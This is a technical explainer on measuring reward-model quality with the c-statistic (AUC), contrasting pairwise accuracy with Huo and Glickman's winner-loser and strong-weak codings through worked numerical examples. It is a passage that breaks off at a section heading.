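# The c-statistic for Bradley-Terry reward models, and what relabelling pairs by the predicted winner changes

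## Reward models, preference pairs and the c-statistic

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Its developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, and they usually test it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, the one a human preferred (the chosen response) and the other (the rejected response). The c-statistic is an older tool, common in medicine, for judging how well scores separate two kinds of case, such as ill and healthy patients. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and machine-learning software usually reports it as AUC.

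Computing an AUC for a reward model is difficult because preference pairs don't come sorted into two classes. In scikit-learn, the standard Python library for this, *roc_auc_score* takes the true class of each case and the model's score for it, and treats the greater of two labels as the positive class. The related function *roc_curve* lets the user specify the positive class, and stops with an error if the user hasn't done so and the labels are not the usual 0 and 1 (or −1 and 1). For a brain scan, the user knows what to enter. For a preference pair, it is natural to enter the chosen score minus the rejected score and label it 1, since the chosen response won. If a reward model has scored 1,000 human-labelled pairs, this gives 1,000 ones and no zeros, and *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) points out that the ROC curve and its area are not properly defined when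 all the labels are the same. Taking the rejected response as the reference in some of the pairs would supply the zeros, but nothing in the data determines which pairs those should be.

### Training on score differences

Reward models exist mainly to stand in for human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

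The network takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. Nobody supplies the right value of r for any response. The data contain only verdicts that one response beat another, and developers need some rule that connects a verdict to two scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, often written σ(r_i − r_j). Equal scores give each response a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored response 0.73, a lead of 2 gives it 0.88, and a lead of 3 gives it 0.95.

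Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929, calling its parameters by a German word for "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*). In sport, each team has one strength, which the statistician estimates from the team's games. A response written for a particular prompt has no such record. Fang and colleagues therefore class the reward model as a special case, in which the objects have no fixed strengths and a function of their features, here a neural network, produces every score.

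The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so the data can determine the scores only up to an additive constant. In a reward model, this constant can differ for each prompt, which matters when a calculation combines scores from different prompts.

The margin m of a preference pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, so it is positive when the model's ranking matches the human's. Pairwise accuracy, a, is the share of pairs with a positive margin. If 780 of the 1,000 pairs have a positive margin, a is 0.78.

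The margin is also what training works on. Under Bradley-Terry, the model's probability for what the human actually did is σ(m), and training by maximum likelihood makes the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

The loss is 0.13 for a pair with a margin of 2, 0.69 for a margin of 0, and 2.13 for a margin of −2. Its slope with respect to the margin m is −(1 − σ(m)). The slope is close to −1 for a pair that the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one it already gets right by a wide margin, so a pair of the second kind has little effect on the weights.

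This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with a score difference in place of the usual weighted sum of inputs and with no intercept. It works even though every outcome is a 1, because the loss is the same whether a pair is recorded from the winner's side or the loser's. Recording it from the loser's side changes the outcome to 0 and the difference to −m. The loss is then −log(1 − σ(−m)), which equals the original −log σ(m) because 1 − σ(−m) = σ(m). Huo and Glickman (2022), in *ROC Analysis for Paired Comparison Data*, make the same point for paired comparisons in general, with sports teams as their example. The estimated strengths don't depend on which team is recorded as the reference in each game, but the ROC curve can.

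So a developer can train a reward model and compute its accuracy without choosing a positive class. But accuracy ignores the size of the margins, which is a fair reason to want a second metric. Margins of 0.01 and 6 each count as one correct pair, though under Bradley-Terry the first corresponds to a nearly even chance that the preferred response wins and the second to near certainty.

### The ROC curve on six cases

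In the ordinary case, everyone agrees on the class. For example, a diagnostic model gives each of six patients a probability of being ill. The two who are ill have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the four who are healthy have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

A doctor turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold and flagging every patient who scores at or above it. The true positive rate is the share of ill patients flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients flagged. Lowering the threshold past one patient at a time gives the following rates.

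| Threshold | Flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | nobody | 0/2 | 0/4 |
| 0.9 | 1 ill | 1/2 | 0/4 |
| 0.7 | 1 ill, 1 healthy | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | 2 ill, 1 healthy | 2/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | 2 ill, 2 healthy | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.3 | 2 ill, 3 healthy | 2/2 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | everybody | 2/2 | 4/4 |

The ROC curve plots the third column against the fourth. It starts at the bottom left, where the doctor flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where the doctor flags everybody. Each additional ill patient the doctor flags moves the curve up by 1/2, and each additional healthy one moves it right by 1/4. Here it goes up, right, up, and then right three times.

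The curve has height 1/2 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis, which contributes 1/8 to the area under it. It has height 1 over the remaining three quarters, which contributes 3/4. The total area is 7/8, or 0.875.

Accuracy, by contrast, needs a single threshold. At 0.5 the doctor classifies five of the six patients correctly. A doctor who flags nobody still gets four out of six, because most of these patients are healthy. Accuracy is often criticised for this sensitivity to unequal classes, and Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) repeat the criticism in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, where they defend AUC against its critics. They also object that accuracy ignores the model's confidence. They describe AUC as a measure of performance at every possible threshold, all weighted equally, with a chance level of 0.5 on any data set.

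Only half of that case, the complaint about confidence, carries over to reward models. Class imbalance doesn't arise because each preference pair has exactly one chosen and one rejected response. Random guessing is therefore right half the time on any set of pairs, and there is no majority class that a model could score well by always predicting.

### Counting pairs instead of drawing curves

Counting pairs gives the same 7/8 without using thresholds. Pairing each ill patient with each healthy one makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs, and we count those in which the ill patient has the higher score. The ill patient at 0.9 scores above all four healthy patients. The ill patient at 0.6 scores above three of them and below the fourth, who is at 0.7, so the ill patient scores higher in 7 of the 8 pairs.

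The agreement is no accident of these numbers. Each step to the right on the curve brings in one healthy patient, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of ill patients who score higher than that healthy patient. With n1 positive and n0 negative cases, each step adds a rectangle of width 1/n0 and of height (positives above this negative)/n1. Summing the rectangles gives

AUC = U / (n1 × n0)

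where U is the number of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher score. Statisticians know this count as the Mann-Whitney U, and had long used it to test whether one group's values tend to exceed another's. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives the identity in this form and credits it to Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They in turn credit Bamber with recognising the connection to the test, and their own paper explained it to radiologists.

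For large samples, there is no need to compare the pairs one by one. The same count comes from ranking all the cases from lowest to highest, adding up the ranks of the n1 positive cases, and subtracting n1(n1 + 1)/2, the smallest total those ranks could have. The two ill patients hold ranks 4 and 6, which add up to 10, and the smallest possible total is 3, so the count is 10 − 3 = 7.

A tie counts as half a win. Suppose the healthy patient at 0.7 had scored 0.6 instead, the same as an ill patient. No threshold can then separate the two, so the curve passes both at once along a diagonal, and the first strip under it becomes a trapezium with an area of 3/16. The total area rises to 15/16. Counting pairs gives the same value, because 7 wins and half a point for the tie make 7.5 out of 8. Hanley and McNeil score every pair this way, with 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

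Their own example has many ties, each of which counts as half a point. A reader rated 109 computed tomography images from patients with neurological problems on a five-step scale, from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Of these, 51 were truly abnormal and 58 were normal, which makes 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image. With only five possible ratings, 310 of the pairs are ties. The abnormal image has the higher rating in another 2,487. Adding half of 310 to 2,487 gives 2,642, and dividing that by 2,958 gives an area of 0.893.

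The c-statistic, or AUC, is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative case, with ties counting half. It is 1 when every positive case outranks every negative one, and it averages 0.5 when scores are unrelated to the class. Some fields rescale it to the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUC − 1, which puts chance at 0.

Values below 0.5 mean that the ranking is backwards, which can happen simply because the wrong class was labelled positive. The example in scikit-learn's documentation has two cases of class 1, with scores of 0.1 and 0.4, and two of class 2, with scores of 0.35 and 0.8. The area is 0.75 with class 2 as the positive class, but 0.25 if class 1 is treated as positive and the scores stay the same.

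The c-statistic depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Raw score differences and the Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from them therefore give the same c-statistic. For the same reason, a high c-statistic is no evidence that the probabilities are right.

Hanley and McNeil recall a result by Green and Swets that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) equals the probability of a correct pick in a two-alternative forced choice. In this experiment, an observer faces two stimuli, one pure noise and one containing a signal, and has to pick the one with the signal. A reward model comparing a chosen and a rejected response seems to be in the same position, which raises the question of whether pairwise accuracy is already the AUC.

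A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is not, in general, equivalent to its c-statistic. The equivalence holds when the two members of each pair are independent random draws, one from the positive cases and one from the negative. But the two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the human compared them only with each other. Matching every chosen response with every rejected one from 1,000 preference pairs gives a million combinations, of which the human judged only 1,000.

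The term "pairwise accuracy" adds to the confusion because it is used in two ways. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, test AI systems that review scientific papers, assuming that weaker papers should draw more comments. They compare every low-quality paper with every high-quality paper in a group and count how often the weaker one has more comments. They call the result pairwise accuracy and note that it is the Mann-Whitney AUC. Their best system scored 0.83, so a random weak paper drew more comments than a random strong one 83% of the time, with ties broken at random. In work on reward models, pairwise accuracy covers only the matched comparisons, so it can differ from an AUC over all the combinations.

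### How benchmarks score reward models

Published evaluations of reward models mostly do not use AUC. RewardBench, which Malik and colleagues call the most widely used of the earlier benchmarks, consists of prompts with one preferred and one inferior response each. A model's score on each of the four subsets is its accuracy, the fraction of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still reports RewardBench results this way. It also uses RM-Bench, which pairs a strong response containing a deliberately injected error with a weaker but more polished response. A model that rewards polish will rank these pairs incorrectly, but RM-Bench also reports accuracy, averaged over difficulty levels.

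RewardBench 2 gives several responses for each of its 1,865 prompts instead of a pair. In five of its six domains, exactly one of four responses is correct, and the model earns credit only if it scores that response above the other three. Random guessing therefore gets 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. Malik and colleagues chose the format partly because a lower chance score leaves more room for strong models to score above it. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. The final score is the unweighted average over the six domains.

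The sixth domain, Ties, comes closest to measuring margins. Its prompts have many right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. A model can therefore lose points for strongly preferring "red" to "green", which plain accuracy would not penalize.

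Benchmarks and evaluations from 2026 use the same kinds of measures. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models adapt to differing preferences, reports pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy and the consistency of rankings across paraphrased prompts. It calls best-of-N accuracy stricter than pairwise accuracy because one wrongly ranked rival fails the whole case. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), built for long research reports, uses accuracy on its 160 pairs and checks both the top choice and the full ranking on larger sets. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) evaluates on five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and describes their tasks as choosing between two responses or selecting the best of several.

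None of these measures uses a threshold or a positive class. Each compares scores within one prompt, as best-of-N sampling does, so the preference for accuracy has a practical basis. How well these measures predict the results of training with the reward model is a separate empirical question.

A c-statistic for the 1,000 pairs requires a labelling convention, because without one there are no negative cases to count against. Huo and Glickman propose two. In the first, the analyst enters every pair twice, once from the winner's side and once from the loser's. This is enough to make the statistic well defined, so the second, relabelling the pairs by the model's predicted winner, is not necessary. Relabelling also changes the meaning of "positive" from a response that won to a prediction that was right. The c-statistic then measures whether the model's predictions are more reliable when its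 margins are wide than when they are narrow, and a model can do well or badly on that regardless of how well it tells winners from losers.

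## Choosing the positive class, and counting each pair from both sides

An analyst can record a preference pair with the chosen response as the reference (outcome 1, score m) or with the rejected one (outcome 0, score −m). This choice is separate for each pair, so N pairs can be coded in 2^N ways, as Huo and Glickman point out. All the codings give the same Bradley-Terry fit, but they can give very different ROC curves.

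Six pairs are enough to show how different. Suppose a reward model, model A, has scored them as follows.

| Pair | Margin | Predicted chance that the chosen response wins | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 0.88 | right |
| 2 | +1.5 | 0.82 | right |
| 3 | +0.8 | 0.69 | right |
| 4 | +0.3 | 0.57 | right |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | wrong |
| 6 | −1.0 | 0.27 | wrong |

Its pairwise accuracy is 4/6, or 0.667.

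If the analyst now takes the winner as the reference in pairs 1 and 2 and the loser in the other four, the two positive cases score 2.0 and 1.5. The four negative cases score −0.8, −0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, which are the remaining margins with their signs reversed. Both positives score above all four negatives, so the AUC is 1.00 even though the model gets a third of its pairs wrong.

Another analyst takes the winner as the reference in pair 6 only. The one positive case scores −1.0, and the negatives score −2.0, −1.5, −0.8, −0.3 and 0.5. The positive case outscores two of the five negatives, so the AUC is 0.40. This analyst would conclude that the model does worse than chance, even though the six pairs, their scores and the human verdicts are the same.

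Of the 64 codings of model A's pairs, 62 have an AUC. In the other two, the chosen response is the reference either every time or never, so there is only one class and the AUC is undefined.

### Which comparisons a coding selects

A single table explains all 62. If pair i supplies a positive case, its score is m_i. If pair j supplies a negative case, its score is −m_j. The positive case scores higher when m_i > −m_j, which is the same as

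m_i + m_j > 0.

So whether the positive case wins depends only on the sum of two margins, and the coding determines which sums the analyst looks at. Here are all the sums for model A.

| | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+2.0** | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| **+1.5** | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **+0.8** | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
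| **+0.3** | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| **−0.5** | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| **−1.0** | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

Each coding uses the rows for pairs recorded from the winner's side and the columns for pairs recorded from the loser's side. The AUC is the fraction of sums that are positive in the cells where those rows and columns cross. The coding that gave 1.00 uses the top two rows and the last four columns, where all eight sums are positive. The coding that gave 0.40 uses the bottom row and the first five columns, where only two of the five sums (1.0 and 0.5) are positive.

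The table is symmetric, so switching the reference in every pair at once leaves the AUC unchanged. The 62 codings therefore form 31 couples, and the two codings in each couple have the same AUC. The AUCs range from 0.40 to 1.00.

A bigger test set doesn't remove the problem. With 1,000 pairs, we could record the pair with the widest margin in either direction from the winner's side and the other 999 from the loser's side. Adding any other margin to the widest one doesn't change its sign, so the AUC is 1 if the model ranked that pair correctly and 0 if it didn't, regardless of how it ranked the other 999.

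### Random order

Nobody would choose such a lopsided coding in good faith. More likely, a data set stores the two responses as A and B in random order and records which one the human preferred. Always taking A as the reference then amounts to choosing the reference at random for each pair.

Huo and Glickman don't analyse this case, but we can work out the answer from the table of sums. No coding uses the diagonal, because a pair can't be on both the winner's side and the loser's side. With fair coins, every two different pairs have the same chance of landing on opposite sides, so every sum off the diagonal is equally likely to be used. The average AUC over all usable codings is therefore the share of those sums that are positive. If we count each combination of two different pairs once, model A has 15 sums, of which 11 are positive, so the average is 0.733.

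As a quick check, the six codings with a single positive case have AUCs of 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which also average 0.733.

Any one set of coin tosses can land some way from that average when there are only six pairs. The standard deviation over model A's 62 codings is 0.13. It shrinks unusually fast as the test set grows, though. If p is the share of positive sums off the diagonal, the standard deviation over random codings is roughly

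√(2p(1 − p)) / N

for large N. It falls in proportion to 1/N, where most sampling errors fall only as 1/√N. With 1,000 pairs and p at 0.73, it is about 0.0006, too small to affect a result reported to two decimal places. This is only the noise from the coin tosses, with the pairs held fixed. The uncertainty from having drawn these 1,000 pairs and not others is much larger.

Random order therefore works as a coding for a large test set, provided the order is unrelated both to which response won and to the model's scores. If response A always comes from a newer language model and response B from an older one, taking A as the reference amounts to coding by a rule, and the average above no longer applies.

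### Coding by a rule

A rule can be a good thing. In sport, the home team is an obvious reference, and analysts already treat it differently from the visitors. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, cites an extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Agresti that accounts for home advantage in baseball. In its simplest form, such a model adds a constant h to the difference in strength:

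P(home team wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h + r_home − r_away)))

With the home team as the reference, the c-statistic is the probability that a random home win had a higher predicted chance of a home win than a random home defeat. This is useful for forecasting home results, but the constant h doesn't affect it, because h raises every home team's score by the same amount and so doesn't change their order.

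Preference pairs have no home side, but an analyst could use another feature, such as length, and always take the longer response as the reference. A positive case is then a pair in which the human preferred the longer response, and the pair's score is the longer response's score minus the shorter one's. The AUC is the probability that this difference is larger in a random pair where the longer response won than in a random pair where it lost. It measures how well the model's scores distinguish these two kinds of pair.

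Suppose the longer response wins pairs 2, 4 and 6 in model A's data. The positive cases then score 1.5, 0.3 and −1.0, and the negative cases score −2.0, −0.8 and 0.5. The positive case scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 0.667.

Adding 3 to the score of the longer response in every pair gives the model a crude bias. The positive cases become 4.5, 3.3 and 2.0, and the negative cases become 1.0, 2.2 and 3.5. All six differences are above zero, so the model picks the longer response every time and is right in only three of the six pairs. The AUC is still 0.667 because the bias raised all six differences by the same amount.

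Whether this is a defect depends on what the analyst wants to know. The length-coded AUC can show that a model's scores contain useful information about quality despite a bias towards long responses, which might interest a developer who could subtract the bias. But best-of-N sampling uses the scores with the bias included, so an AUC that ignores the bias is misleading for a developer who plans to use the model that way.

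At the other extreme, a model might always score the longer response 3 points higher. Every pair then has the same score under length coding, so all comparisons are ties and the AUC is 0.5. If humans preferred the longer response in 60% of the pairs, this model would have an accuracy of 0.60.

So a rule-based AUC is specific to its rule. Two rules applied to the same pairs can give different AUCs and both be correct, so a reported AUC means little without the rule. People evaluating a reward model usually want a general number that doesn't single out length, authorship or any other property of the responses.

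### Entering every pair twice

Huo and Glickman's first method avoids choosing a positive class by using both sides of every comparison. It counts the winner as a success and the loser as a failure, so every comparison contains one of each.

1. Record each pair from the winner's side, with outcome 1 and score m. This gives N positive cases.
2. Record each pair again from the loser's side, with outcome 0 and score −m. This gives N negative cases.
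3. Put the two sets together in one table of 2N rows.
4. Compare every positive case with every negative case. Count 1 if the positive case scores higher and 1/2 for a tie, and divide the total by N².

In the original, which deals with sports teams, each row has a 1 for the reference team, a −1 for its opponent and zeros for everyone else. Multiplying the row by the estimated strengths gives the difference in strength between the two teams. A reward model gives that difference directly, so the analyst doesn't need the matrices. In scikit-learn, the calculation takes one call to *roc_auc_score*, with N ones followed by N zeros as the classes and the margins followed by the negated margins as the scores.

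The result is the winner-loser c-statistic. By the rule for sums, it equals

c_WL = (number of ordered pairs (i, j) with m_i + m_j > 0) / N²

with sums of exactly zero counting half. "Ordered" means that (1, 2) and (2, 1) both count, and the case i = j is included. In the table for model A, this is simply every cell. The rows contain 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 positive sums, which add up to 26, so the statistic is 26/36, or 0.722.

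Huo and Glickman interpret the c-statistic as the chance that the model gave a randomly drawn winner better odds than a randomly drawn loser. The winner and loser usually come from different pairs. Of model A's 36 comparisons, only the six on the diagonal compare a chosen response with the rejected response from its own pair. With 1,000 preference pairs, only 1,000 of the million comparisons do so.

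Model A got pair 5 wrong, giving the winner only a 0.38 chance. That winner still counts as beating the losers of pairs 1, 2 and 3, because the model gave them chances of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.31. These responses answer different prompts, and each probability is a response's chance of beating its own rival, so the comparison doesn't mean that the model rates the winner of pair 5 as better written than those losers. Adding a constant to both scores in a pair therefore doesn't change their probabilities.

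The construction also makes the ROC curve symmetric about the line from the top left corner to the bottom right, because the negative scores are a mirror image of the positive ones. The curve crosses that line where the threshold is zero. At that threshold, the true positive rate is the share of pairs with a positive margin, which is the accuracy a, and the false positive rate is 1 − a. For model A, these rates are 4/6 and 2/6. Accuracy thus gives one point on the winner-loser curve, where the true positive and true negative rates are equal, as one would expect if preference pairs have no separate positive class. *RewardUQ* (2026) also makes this point.

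Doubling the rows may look like a way of inventing data. Huo and Glickman are explicit that the amount of information stays the same, and software that treats the 2N rows as independent will get the standard error wrong. The estimate itself has no such trouble. It is almost the same number as the average over random codings, from which it differs only by including the diagonal:

c_WL = ((N − 1) × p + a) / N

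For model A, that is (5 × 0.733 + 0.667)/6 = 0.722. With 1,000 pairs, the diagonal makes up a thousandth of the table, so the gap between c_WL and p is always less than 0.001. An analyst who takes response A as the reference in a large, properly shuffled data set will therefore get a value close to the winner-loser statistic. Entering each pair twice gives every analyst exactly the same number.

The winner-loser statistic also treats both sides of a pair the same way, so the length bias from the earlier example affects it. Adding 3 to the longer response's score changes the margins to −1.0, 4.5, −2.2, 3.3, −3.5 and 2.0. The winner-loser statistic falls from 0.722 to 0.583, while the length-coded AUC stays at 0.667.

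### Four sports leagues

Huo and Glickman fitted a Bradley-Terry model to one season of results from each of the four big North American leagues (2017 or 2017–18) and drew the winner-loser curve for each. They report the areas under these curves in a standardised form, after subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by the square root of the number of games each team plays. The middle column below shows these figures converted back to areas.

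| League | Games in the data | Winner-loser c-statistic | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 2,430 | 0.609 | 1.387 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 1,271 | 0.662 | 1.467 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 1,230 | 0.735 | 2.128 |
| American football (NFL) | 256 | 0.825 | 1.300 |

Baseball's curve lies close to the diagonal, which Huo and Glickman link to how evenly matched the teams are. The Cleveland Indians, the baseball team the model rated strongest, won only 63% of their games. The top-rated basketball team, the Houston Rockets, won 80%.

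American football has the highest raw figure and the lowest standardised one. Each team plays only 16 games, compared with 162 in baseball, so luck has a large effect on a team's record. Huo and Glickman standardise for this reason. Their standardised figures rank the leagues in the same order as the relative standard deviation of win percentages, an established measure of competitive balance. On both measures, basketball is the least balanced of the four leagues and American football is the most balanced.

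Another reason to distrust the 0.825 is that the model learned the teams' strengths from the same games it then predicted. A team that won several close games by luck gets a high strength, which makes those wins look like correct predictions. With 32 strengths to estimate from 256 games, this could push the area well above 0.5 even in a league of identical teams. The same problem can arise with reward models if developers compute the statistic on training pairs. On pairs kept out of training, 0.5 is the right benchmark for a model whose scores are unrelated to the human's choice.

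### Accuracy with wide margins weighted more

Reading the winner-loser statistic as a probability is correct but hard to use, because few developers have a reason to care how a winner on one prompt compares with a loser on another. The table of sums leads to a more practical reading of the statistic, as a kind of accuracy.

The sum of two margins takes the sign of the one with the larger absolute value, so the pair with the widest margin determines the sign of every cell in its row and column. In model A this is pair 1, whose row and column have six cells each and share one, making 11 in total. The model ranked pair 1 correctly, so all 11 are positive. Of the remaining cells, the pair with the next widest margin determines 9, the one after that 7, and so on down to 1.

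In general, if the pairs are ranked by absolute margin, from 1 for the narrowest to N for the widest, the pair of rank R determines 2R − 1 cells. All of them count towards the statistic if the model predicted that pair's winner correctly, and none do otherwise.

| Pair | Margin | Rank by size | Cells decided | Cells counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | +1.5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
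| 6 | −1.0 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 36 | 26 |

Plain accuracy gives every pair the same weight, 1/N. The winner-loser c-statistic gives a pair the weight (2R − 1)/N². With 1,000 pairs, the pair with the widest margin has nearly twice the weight it has in accuracy, a pair with a middle-ranked margin has about the same weight, and the pair with the narrowest margin has a weight of one millionth.

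Statisticians have used these ranks since 1945, when Frank Wilcoxon introduced the signed-rank test. Its statistic, W, is the sum of the ranks of the positive values. For model A, W is 6 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 15. Adding up 2R − 1 over the correct pairs gives twice W minus the number of correct pairs, so

c_WL = (2W − number correct) / N²

which for model A is (30 − 4)/36, or 0.722 again. The formula assumes that no margin is zero and no two have the same size.

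Huo and Glickman identify their statistic with the Mann-Whitney U, which compares two separate samples, and don't mention the signed-rank test. But one of the formulas they use to relate their two c-statistics is very close to the signed-rank statistic. It weights each correct prediction by the number of games with a less confident prediction, plus half the number of games between the same two teams. When no matchup repeats, as with preference pairs, that weight is R − 1/2. Doubling it and dividing by N² gives the formula above.

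The other half of the connection is a textbook result. Ferguson (2005), in *U-Statistics*, writes W as the number of positive values plus the number of combinations of two different values with a positive sum. For Model A, this is 4 + 11 = 15. Treibergs (2014) proves the same identity in *Carapace Example*, a set of course notes. In the table of sums, W is the number of positive cells on or above the diagonal. The winner-loser statistic also counts the positive cells below the diagonal, so the formula doubles W and subtracts the number of positive diagonal cells, which would otherwise be counted twice.

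Ferguson's split also isolates pairwise accuracy, which is the number of positive values divided by N. The count itself is the statistic of the sign test, an older and simpler alternative to Wilcoxon's signed-rank test. Choosing between accuracy and the winner-loser c-statistic therefore amounts to choosing between the sign test and the signed-rank test.

Ferguson calls the sign test "quick and dirty" and the signed-rank test the better choice for anyone with more time. That advice is about testing whether paired differences are symmetric around zero, and it doesn't settle which number to report for a reward model. Few people doubt that a trained reward model beats guessing, so what matters is by how much. Accuracy estimates the probability that a random margin is positive. In large samples the signed-rank statistic depends mainly on the sums of two different margins, so it estimates the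 probability that two random margins have a positive sum, as *Another Argument in Favour of Wilcoxon's Signed Rank Test* (2013) sets out.

These two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose a model agrees with the human on 70 of 100 pairs, but each of its 30 mistakes has a wider margin than any of its correct rankings. The sum of two margins is then positive only when both come from correctly ranked pairs, which happens in 70 × 70 of the 10,000 cells. The winner-loser c-statistic is therefore 0.49, slightly below chance. If the mistakes had the 30 narrowest margins instead, the sum would be negative only when both margins came from mistakes, and the statistic would be 0.91.

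For a given accuracy a, the winner-loser statistic can lie anywhere from about a² to about 1 − (1 − a)². For the 1,000 pairs with an accuracy of 0.78, the range is 0.61 to 0.95. The statistic's place in this range depends on how the margins of the correct rankings compare with those of the mistakes. Huo and Glickman's other statistic measures only this comparison, by relabelling the pairs. If all the margins had the same size, the winner-loser statistic would equal accuracy. It is higher than accuracy when the correct rankings tend to have wider margins than the mistakes, as they do for model A.

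The extra weight on wide margins partly addresses the complaint that accuracy ignores confidence. But the weights come from each model's own margins, so two models tested on the same pairs are scored on different scales, and a pair that counts heavily for one may hardly count for the other.

The weights also favour easy pairs. Suppose a test set has 500 easy pairs and 500 hard ones. The model ranks all the easy pairs correctly and by wide margins. On the hard pairs its margins are narrow, and it is right half the time, with the mistakes spread evenly over the ranks. Its accuracy is 0.75. The easy pairs hold the top 500 ranks and therefore three quarters of the total weight, so the winner-loser statistic is 0.875. If a new version gets 60% of the hard pairs right, accuracy rises by 0.05 but the winner-loser statistic rises by only 0.025, even if the developer built the hard pairs to find out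 whether the model can judge subtle differences.

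## Relabelling each pair by the model's predicted winner

Huo and Glickman's second method enters each pair only once, with the model's predicted winner as the reference. The predicted winner is the team with the higher estimated strength in their sports data, or the response with the higher score in a preference pair.

1. Take the higher-scored response in each pair as the reference.
2. Use the size of the margin, |m|, as the pair's score.
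3. Label the pair 1 if the human also preferred the reference response, and 0 if the human preferred the other one.
4. Compare every pair labelled 1 with every pair labelled 0. Count 1 if the pair labelled 1 has the wider margin and 1/2 for a tie, and divide the total by the number of comparisons.

The result is the strong-weak c-statistic, or c_SW. The name comes from sport, where Huo and Glickman call a winner strong if it was the favourite and weak if it was the underdog. Their score is the favourite's predicted chance of winning. This chance runs from 0.5 to 1 and rises with |m|, so using |m| as the score gives the same statistic.

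Here are model A's six pairs again, relabelled.

| Pair | Size of margin | Predicted chance that the higher-scored response wins | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0 |

Four positive and two negative cases make eight comparisons. Pairs 1 and 2 have wider margins than both mistakes, pair 3 has a wider margin than one of them, and pair 4 has the narrowest margin of all. The positive case therefore has the wider margin in five of the eight comparisons, so c_SW is 0.625.

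Relabelling by the predicted winner gives one of the 62 codings of model A's pairs that have an AUC. The reference is the chosen response in pairs 1 to 4 and the rejected response in pairs 5 and 6, and five of the eight sums where rows 1 to 4 cross columns 5 and 6 are positive. Analysts with the same scores will arrive at the same coding, which removes the ambiguity, but a second reward model tested on the same pairs will usually produce a different one.

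An analyst could also take the predicted loser as the reference. Each pair's score is then −|m|, and the positive cases are the two mistakes, which score −0.5 and −1.0. The first scores higher than three of the four correct rankings and the second scores higher than two, so the c-statistic is again 5/8. An analyst who swaps the labels but forgets the minus sign will get 0.375.

### What "positive" now means

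The Mann-Whitney formula and the probability interpretation still apply. In the formula, n1 is now the number of pairs the model ranked correctly, and n0 is the number it ranked incorrectly. The strong-weak c-statistic is the probability that a random correctly ranked pair has a wider margin than a random incorrectly ranked pair.

After relabelling, a positive case is a pair on which the model was right. A c-statistic of 0.5 now means that the size of the margin doesn't help predict whether the model is right. This doesn't mean that the model is guessing, since even a perfect model can score 0.5 if all its pairs are equally hard.

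The statistic does not depend on how often the model is correct. Suppose the test set had ten copies of each pair that model A ranked correctly and one copy of each mistake. The model would be right on 40 of 42 pairs, an accuracy of 0.95, but c_SW would still be 0.625 (50 of 80 comparisons). A model with no mistakes has no strong-weak statistic, because it has no negative cases.

### Splitting the table of sums by sign

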